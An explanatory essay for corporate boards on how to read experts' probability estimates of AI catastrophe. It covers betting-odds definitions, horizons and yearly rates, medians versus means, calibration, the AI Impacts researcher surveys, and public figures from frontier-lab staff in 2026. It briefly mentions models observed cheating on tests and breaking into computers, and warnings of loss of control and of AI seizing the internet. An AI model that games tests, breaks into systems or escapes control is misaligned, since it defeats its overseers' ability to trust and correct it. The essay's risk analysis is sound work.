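# Estimates of harm from AI by the scientists who build it, and how boards should weigh them

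## What a probability of AI harm states

For more than a decade, people who build, study and forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have estimated the probability that it will do serious harm, in surveys, interviews and forecasting tournaments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists estimates of catastrophe that range from under 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. People call such a figure a p(doom), meaning one person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

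Before a board acts on figures like these, it needs to know what kind of numbers they are. "Board" here means the directors or trustees of an organisation that builds, uses, insures or invests in AI.

### Degrees of belief

The published probabilities of AI catastrophe are subjective, which means they express how strongly a person expects the event, on a scale from 0% to 100%. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from the records of many houses, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a classic way to measure a subjective probability, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If that price is 10p, her probability is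 10%.

Real bets work badly for disasters because the winner may be unable to spend the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers therefore ask only which price a person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands. Some people have no single fair price and would accept anything from, say, 2p to 20p, so their honest answer is a range.

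If an expert's probabilities are treated as fair prices for bets, they must at least be consistent with each other. Suppose an expert gives 10% to a week-long power cut caused by AI next year and 5% to a week-long power cut from any cause in the same year. If each bet pays £1, a trader could sell her the first for 10p, buy the second from her for 5p, and keep at least 5p whatever happened to the grid. A board can run this check on any expert with two questions and no technical knowledge. However, the check detects little besides inconsistency. A person's probabilities can be consistent and still far from the truth, so experts who give 0.01% and 99.9% to the same harm can both pass.

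People who lack knowledge of a subject usually adopt the probability given by someone who has it. A person who trusts a weather forecaster and hears her put the chance of rain at 10% will put it at 10% too. People cannot do this with AI harm because the experts give incompatible probabilities.

### Event, size, horizon and conditions

Some estimates seem incompatible only because people are answering different questions. An estimate has a definite meaning only if it specifies which event it concerns, how large the harm must be, by what date, and under what conditions. Casual statements of p(doom) often specify none of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

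Three sizes of harm recur in the more careful sources, and they form a rough ladder:

- An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. This threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the results of a panel survey.
- A catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people. The same survey asked about it.
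- Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the wording that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put to researchers.

An estimate can depend more on the severity of the harm in question than on which expert gives it. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% probability to an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and no more than 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year.

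The harms on this ladder also do not fall into a neat order. Fifty deaths and $100 billion in losses are very unequal harms. A scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rates 1 to 99 deaths as "substantial" but $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic", the same level as more than a million deaths. Disempowerment, at the top of the ladder, need not involve mass death, so a person could consistently give a higher probability to "extinction or disempowerment" than to the death of 10% of humanity.

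Conditions are the easiest of the four to overlook. A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 under two scenarios. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, the median expert gave 2%. If it is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median was 10%. Neither number is the panel's overall forecast, though a newspaper that prints the 10% without its condition makes it look like one. To get an overall forecast, a reader must weight each figure by the probability of its condition. If these were the only possible scenarios and were equally likely, the overall probability would be 6%.

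A survey question can also state a condition in parentheses. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) took the extinction question that AI researchers had answered in 2023 and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They put it to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added condition may explain part of that gap, but nobody can say how much, because the audience had chosen to attend the talk, they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

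### From a horizon to a yearly rate

Estimates with different end dates are hard to compare, and boards mostly plan by the year. The usual remedy is to convert each estimate to a constant yearly rate. If a harm has the same rate *h* every year, the chance of getting through *t* years without it is e^(−*ht*), so the probability *p* of suffering it at some point in those years is 1 − e^(−*ht*). Solving for the rate gives

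*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*

where ln is the natural logarithm, a key on any scientific calculator. A 10% chance over ten years gives −ln(0.9)/10, or 0.0105: about 1% a year. A director serving a three-year term would face a chance of about 3% during it.

Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when the probability is small, but the result is too low when the probability is large. The 62% chance of a 50-death or $100 billion event, counted from the survey in mid-2026 to the end of 2050, works out at nearly 4% a year, while division would give 2.5%.

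The weak point is the assumption that the yearly risk is constant. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 5% probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, and 10% by 2100. Those figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year over the following half-century, so these experts expect the yearly risk to be higher in the earlier decades. A single rate for the whole century would understate the risk in the years a present board has to plan for. If a question has no end date, like the extinction question that Kestin and Soares borrowed, the answer can't be converted to a yearly rate.

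### Medians and means

Reports of what "experts think" reduce hundreds or thousands of answers to one figure, which can depend on whether it is a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the same 1,321 answers gave a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

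An example with five imaginary experts reproduces the gap between the mean and the median. If they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Nobody can answer below zero, so when most answers are low, extreme answers can only be high, and a few of them pull the mean above the median. If the most worried expert answered 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to almost 24% and the median would stay at 5%.

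When most answers are high, the few low ones pull the mean below the median. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within two years and within 30 years of reaching roughly human ability. The median for two years was 10% and the mean was 19%, while the median for 30 years was 75% and the mean was 62%.

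Headlines of 5% and 16% may come from the same data, with one reporting the median and the other the mean. The median hides a worried minority, and the mean can make that minority's view look widely shared. A board should ask for both figures, and for the share of respondents whose estimates exceed a level that would matter to it, such as 10%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

None of this shows whether the people answering are good at estimating probabilities. The basic test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition, under which about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 30% occur in the long run. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* also applies the test to ranges. If a forecaster gives ranges that she is 75% sure of, the true value should fall inside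 them 75% of the time.

A single forecast can hardly ever fail this test, so judging a forecaster requires a series of forecasts. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened may have been exactly right, since one in ten such events should happen.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day, which is the base rate, or overall frequency of rain. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Mathematicians have found procedures that guarantee calibrated forecasts for any sequence of wet and dry days, using no knowledge of weather.

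The Brier score separates the two forecasters. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. For one wet day and one dry day:

- The forecaster who says 100%, then 0%: ((1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)²) / 2 = 0
- The forecaster who says 50% both times: ((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.25

Foster and Hart split the score into two parts. One measures miscalibration, and the other, which they call refinement, measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. Expertise shows in refinement, because it takes knowledge to tell which days will be wet and which will be dry.

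A low Brier score means little without a baseline for comparison. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a person who says 0% every time scores 0.01, which looks excellent but reflects no skill. Anyone who gives a board a Brier score should also say what a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored on the same questions.

### Whose estimates

Four groups supply most of the figures in circulation. The first is the thousands of researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. They know the technology at first hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The second is the staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These staff can see unreleased systems and internal tests, but their salaries, shares and reputations depend on the industry, and an outsider cannot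 easily tell whether that raises or lowers their public estimates.

AI safety specialists study how advanced systems could cause disasters and how to prevent them. They have usually thought about the question longest, but many joined the field because they were already worried, so a high average among them partly reflects who joins. Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists who earned the name through a measured record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) adds that this record covers "short time horizons".

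These groups overlap, since company researchers publish at conferences and some safety specialists work for the companies. Studies also combine the groups differently, so "experts" refers to different mixes of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which produced the Forecasting Research Institute's figures above. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, made up of specialists worried about AI and sceptical forecasters.

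### Harms that have not happened

Calculating calibration and Brier scores requires knowing whether the forecast events happened. The largest harms on the ladder have never occurred, and no one has a track record, good or bad, of forecasting AI catastrophes. If humans went extinct, no one could score the forecasts.

Forecasts of rare accidents are harder to check, even when the outcomes are known. Suppose two experts dispute whether a certain kind of AI accident has a 1% or a 5% chance in any one year at a typical firm, and a board follows 20 such firms for a year. The chance of seeing no accident is 82% if the first estimate is right and 36% if the second is. A year without accidents therefore favours the lower estimate by only a little over two to one, yet the two experts may recommend very different budgets.

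Forecasters can show a record only on other questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next year or how much money will be lost to cybercrime. Calibration can be measured across unrelated questions, so such records are easy to compile. Applying them to a catastrophe decades away assumes that the forecasters' calibration carries over, and no score can confirm that in time to be useful. This makes it hard to settle disputes like the one the economist Ezra Karger discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters give much lower probabilities of catastrophe than subject experts do. The superforecasters have the better-documented record and the experts know more about the subject, but neither advantage has been tested on the question at issue.

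## Surveys of researchers who publish on AI

The best-known estimate from AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which found a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants, is the best documented.

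### Sampling and response

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in the previous year in any of six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods that Grace published in October 2025, they wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because mentioning it might have attracted people who already worried about it. Most respondents received $50.

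About 15% of those contacted took part, between 5 and 24 October 2023. That response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed each person only some of the questions, chosen at random. The 5% median is therefore based on 1,321 answers rather than 2,778. Most of the other respondents never saw the question, though some readers have assumed that they skipped it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

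### Four versions of the extinction question

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, Grace and colleagues asked everyone to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, and each person received one at random.

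| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

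The medians are close together, and Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent. However, the median for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction through AI of any kind. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction by any route. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual contradicted herself. People often give an event a higher probability when the question describes how it might happen, which may explain the difference.

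The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates how much answers differed between the two versions. The share of people who answered 10% or more differed by only four points, which could be due to chance in who received which version. The median doubled because respondents like round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%.

The discrepancy is larger in the means, which were 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. One would expect the first figure to be higher, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the 9% already assumes that very powerful machines exist. One possible explanation is that the first question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so a higher figure for disaster meant a lower one for something else, while the second gave them a blank box. Some respondents may also regard disempowerment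 as bad but not extremely bad. Whatever the reason, changing the form of the question cut the average by almost half.

If the risk is constant, the median of 5% for the version with a 100-year limit equals about 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000.

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. On the question with five outcomes, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance.

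### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones, the results overstate worry in the field. Grace and colleagues did not have the non-respondents' opinions, so they looked for indirect signs of this bias.

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the extinction questions are unlikely to have driven the sceptics away. AI Impacts adds that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably quit before the third page, where extinction first came up.

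The team also looked up the background of many non-respondents. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond. Those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents, so their lower response rate makes the survey's estimates slightly too low.

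The median was still 5% when AI Impacts recalculated it from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". Safety campaigners therefore did not produce the median, but they may have raised the mean, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were also more willing to take part, the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more are both somewhat too high.

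A rough calculation shows that the researchers who did not respond could have lowered the median estimate. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, slightly under half of all the researchers contacted would be at 5% or above, and the median would drop below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%. None of the checks can rule out a difference of ten percentage points between respondents and non-respondents.

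*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expected AI to fail or end in disaster had reason to choose another career.

The survey's funding is another reason for suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it and both also fund work on reducing AI risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. The team has also published its questions and anonymised data, which is a better safeguard because others can redo the analysis.

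### Tasks, occupations and dates

The survey's largest wording effect was on forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 the same about every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

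The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, which exceeded sixty years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may well have led them to give later dates.

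A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. For every milestone, half the respondents gave the year by which it would have a given chance of happening, and half gave its chance of happening by a given year. For the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities.

Each of these dates also depends on a calculation. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance in ten years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The claim that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore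 rests on one wording of the question and one method of calculation. A board that plans around such a date should ask what the date would have been under the other wording.

The extinction answers varied much less across the four versions of the question, but those versions may share a bias. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. People who seldom deal with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might do the same, though training in mathematics should protect them somewhat. Their own survey provides evidence against this, because the respondents who had thought most about AI risk, and so had the most practice with such numbers,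 gave higher estimates.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes his complaint that they presuppose the danger, because asking researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction already promotes the idea that it might. The wording of one question gives his objection some support. It required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher believes, and offered human extinction as its only example of an extremely bad outcome.

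Grace's *FAQ* answers criticisms of this kind. She points out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up, that the direct question about extinction came at the end, and that different versions of the question produced similar medians. She also argues that even rough guesses are informative. For example, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI feared extinction, and the survey shows that this was false. But she does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she would rather they prompt closer analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures.

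This is a good reply to the charge that the whole questionnaire leans towards doom, but a weaker one to Dietterich's narrower point. Every version of the question mentioned extinction, so similar answers across the versions cannot show what researchers would have said without that prompt. Respondents who found the idea absurd could enter 0%, but someone who first came across it on the form might well have felt that 0% was reckless and 5% was modest.

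### What researchers worry about unprompted

A team at University College London avoided this difficulty by asking researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report answers from more than 4,000 people working in industry, universities and government in over 90 countries. The team sorted the replies by hand.

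According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team's own summary, only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named an existential threat as their greatest worry. Malicious use was named by 11%, misuse by 10%, misinformation by 9% and job losses by 7%.

The answer in the summary's title, "Our survey suggests not", claims more than the data can support. The 3% are the people who put existential threat above everything else. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is certain may well name misinformation, and would then count as unconcerned about extinction. The result does support part of Dietterich's case, since extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first. But it gives no reason to doubt that those who answered 5% in the other survey meant it.

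The London team's survey also had a lower response rate. AI Impacts, which prefers its own survey, puts the rate at 4%. It says the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and did not report any attempt to measure non-response bias.

On nearer harms the two surveys largely agree. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

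- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- worsening economic inequality: 71%

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked below all of these. Still, more than 30% of respondents expressed at least substantial concern about each of the eleven scenarios.

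A board can use this list to decide which harms to look into, but not how much to spend on each. "Concern" mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and Grace and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two. Deepfakes may have come first because they are already common, and engineered viruses may have ranked high because they could kill millions.

The same survey shows that a researcher's estimate of the probability of disaster is a poor guide to the policy they favour. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster. Seventy per cent wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. Yet 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost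 entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Changes between rounds

The survey rounds can be compared because the questions have hardly changed since 2016. The 2016 results first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace and colleagues presented them alongside the later results.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% date for all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
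| 50% date for all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want a higher priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years closer. It had moved by one year in the previous six. The team expanded its list of venues from two to six between the two surveys, but this probably does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two venues held much the same views as the rest.

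The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout, but from 2022 to 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. By 2023, researchers expected very capable machines sooner and, on average, feared them slightly less. The median may have stayed the same partly out of habit, since 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and people can keep giving that answer despite new developments.

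AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the title, expected dates seem to have kept moving closer. Even those answers are now about two years old.

### How the choice of respondents changes the estimate

Other surveys of researchers have produced lower figures. In a 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, Zhang and others contacted 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 responded. The respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 2%. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the field's researchers took part.

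People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, to 95%.

The safety leaders' 25% works out to nearly 0.4% a year, seven or eight times the 0.05% a year from the 100-year version of the researchers' question. The difference may come partly from AI progress in the two and a half years between the surveys, and partly from the word "disempowerment", which the safety leaders understood in different ways. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that a future with permanent disempowerment might not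 be a bad one.

The audience at Soares's Harvard talk gave even higher estimates. Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean of the estimates given before the talk was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, though the two groups answered slightly different questions.

The estimates rise with the respondents' prior interest in the danger. This may only reflect who joins the field or attends the talk, but the arguments for danger may also be strong and worry people who study them. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, someone would have to record people's estimates before and after they took up the subject, and compare them with the estimates of similar people who never did.

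Until then, a board should give more weight to surveys that start from a fixed list of people than to surveys of whoever attends an event. With a list, researchers can at least count the people who did not answer and calculate, as above, how much their absence could change the result. They cannot do this for an event audience, because there is no record of who knew about the event and did not attend.

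## What staff and heads of AI companies say in public

The estimates of AI risk that reached the most people in 2026 came from a few people who work or used to work at frontier AI companies. They know the newest systems better than most survey respondents do. But like the audience at the Harvard talk, they are a self-selected group, and nobody can count the colleagues who stayed silent.

### The warnings of September 2026

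On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon gave no probability, and "could" is consistent with one chance in a thousand or one in two. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that his former employers' safety work was inadequate against the competitive pressure on it, not that it was a sham. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

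Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

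Hubinger puts the chance that every human dies by September 2036 at "more than 10%". The surveys asked about a broader outcome, "extinction or disempowerment". His figure is a minimum, so his full estimate could be 11% or 60%. The Next Web points out that it is his own estimate, not a company forecast. Spread evenly over the ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, which is about twenty times the yearly rate implied by the researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years.

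Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risk low. If so, he expects most of the danger later in the ten-year period. If the 10% chance fell entirely in the last five years, the risk would be about 2% a year during those years.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a similar figure in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story of 29 September that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The story gives no timeframe for his estimate.

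Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no number, so one director might read "meaningful" as 1% and another as 30%. His warning is also about loss of control, which could be permanent without causing human extinction.

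### Amodei, Hinton and LeCun

Amodei gave his best-known figure in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. That phrase could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or something less severe. In September 2026 he warned that in six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents in seizing control of the whole internet (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). He gave no probability for this, but people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether AI has come near that ability.

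Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, put his p(doom) at 10% to 20% in a CNN interview in August 2026. In the same interview he called such figures a "gut feeling" and said, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, also considers every such figure a wild guess, but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison can't be converted into a percentage without knowing his probability of nuclear war. A figure of under 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's, circulates under LeCun's name.

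| Person | Event | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | AI "could kill us all" | none | end of the decade |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | over 10% | next decade |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | human extinction | at least 10% | no date |
| Christiano, safety researcher | irreversible loss of control | "meaningful risk" | "very near term" |
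| Amodei, Anthropic | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | no date |
| Hinton, academic | "doom" | 10–20% | no date |
| LeCun, AMI Labs | "doom" | well below nuclear holocaust | no date |

Only Hubinger's estimate has an event, a number and a date. None of the quoted statements includes a condition, such as what governments or rival companies do in the meantime.

Other company heads have given even vaguer estimates. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists him at 10% to 30%. She lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at "more than 0%".

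### How numbers lose their terms

Amanda Shendruk, a data journalist, correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade", but a few lines later she describes it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". She may have confused it with Coxon's "end of the decade". The error makes the claim much stronger, because a 10% chance between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than double the annual rate implied by Hubinger's wording.

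The coverage contained other slips. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the first sentence. Maxwell reduced "more than 10%" to "10%" in her headline, and her summary adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's sentence lacks. With that condition, the 10% would apply only if such safeguards were missing, and the overall risk could be much lower.

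The outcome attached to Amodei's estimate has also changed in retelling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes his p(doom) as a 10% to 25% probability that AI "destroys humanity". On stage in 2025 he spoke of things going very badly, which could also mean something less than that. He may have given the 10% to 25% range or spoken of humanity's destruction on another occasion, but a director who has only the news story cannot tell. Somebody should find the speaker's original statement before a figure goes into board papers.

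### The objection that nobody measured anything

Shendruk's main argument, which does not depend on the date, is that Hubinger's 10% is "a hunch with a percent sign" that the public accepts because of his reputation. Forecasters base the chance of rain on physics and long records, she writes, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction. In her view, combining many hunches like his only produces another hunch. She adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos.

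No data produced the 10% figure, as Hinton would agree, but that doesn't make it meaningless. People facing an unprecedented event have to act on their expectations. A board that discards every estimate not based on observed frequencies still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and a decision to spend nothing would also rest on a hunch, namely that the risk is negligible.

Her criticism applies most strongly to the precision of the number. Researchers have observed models cheating on tests and breaking into computers, so there is evidence for some early steps in the argument for catastrophe, but no one has observed how often such behaviour leads to disaster. A reader can therefore conclude from Hubinger's post that a well-informed person considers extinction a serious possibility this decade or next, but should not budget as if 10% were better supported than 3% or 30%.

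### What the signatories agreed to

Joint statements have many signatories but contain less about probability than individuals' posts do. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, interprets this as putting the three risks "on the same footing".

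The signatories made a weaker claim, because they called the risk a priority without saying how likely it was. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at only 0.1% could honestly sign, since a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He argues that AI systems have so far improved parts of their own machinery only under human direction, which is very different from a runaway process.

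In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. The signatories asserted that:

- the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research
- there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will rapidly outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems
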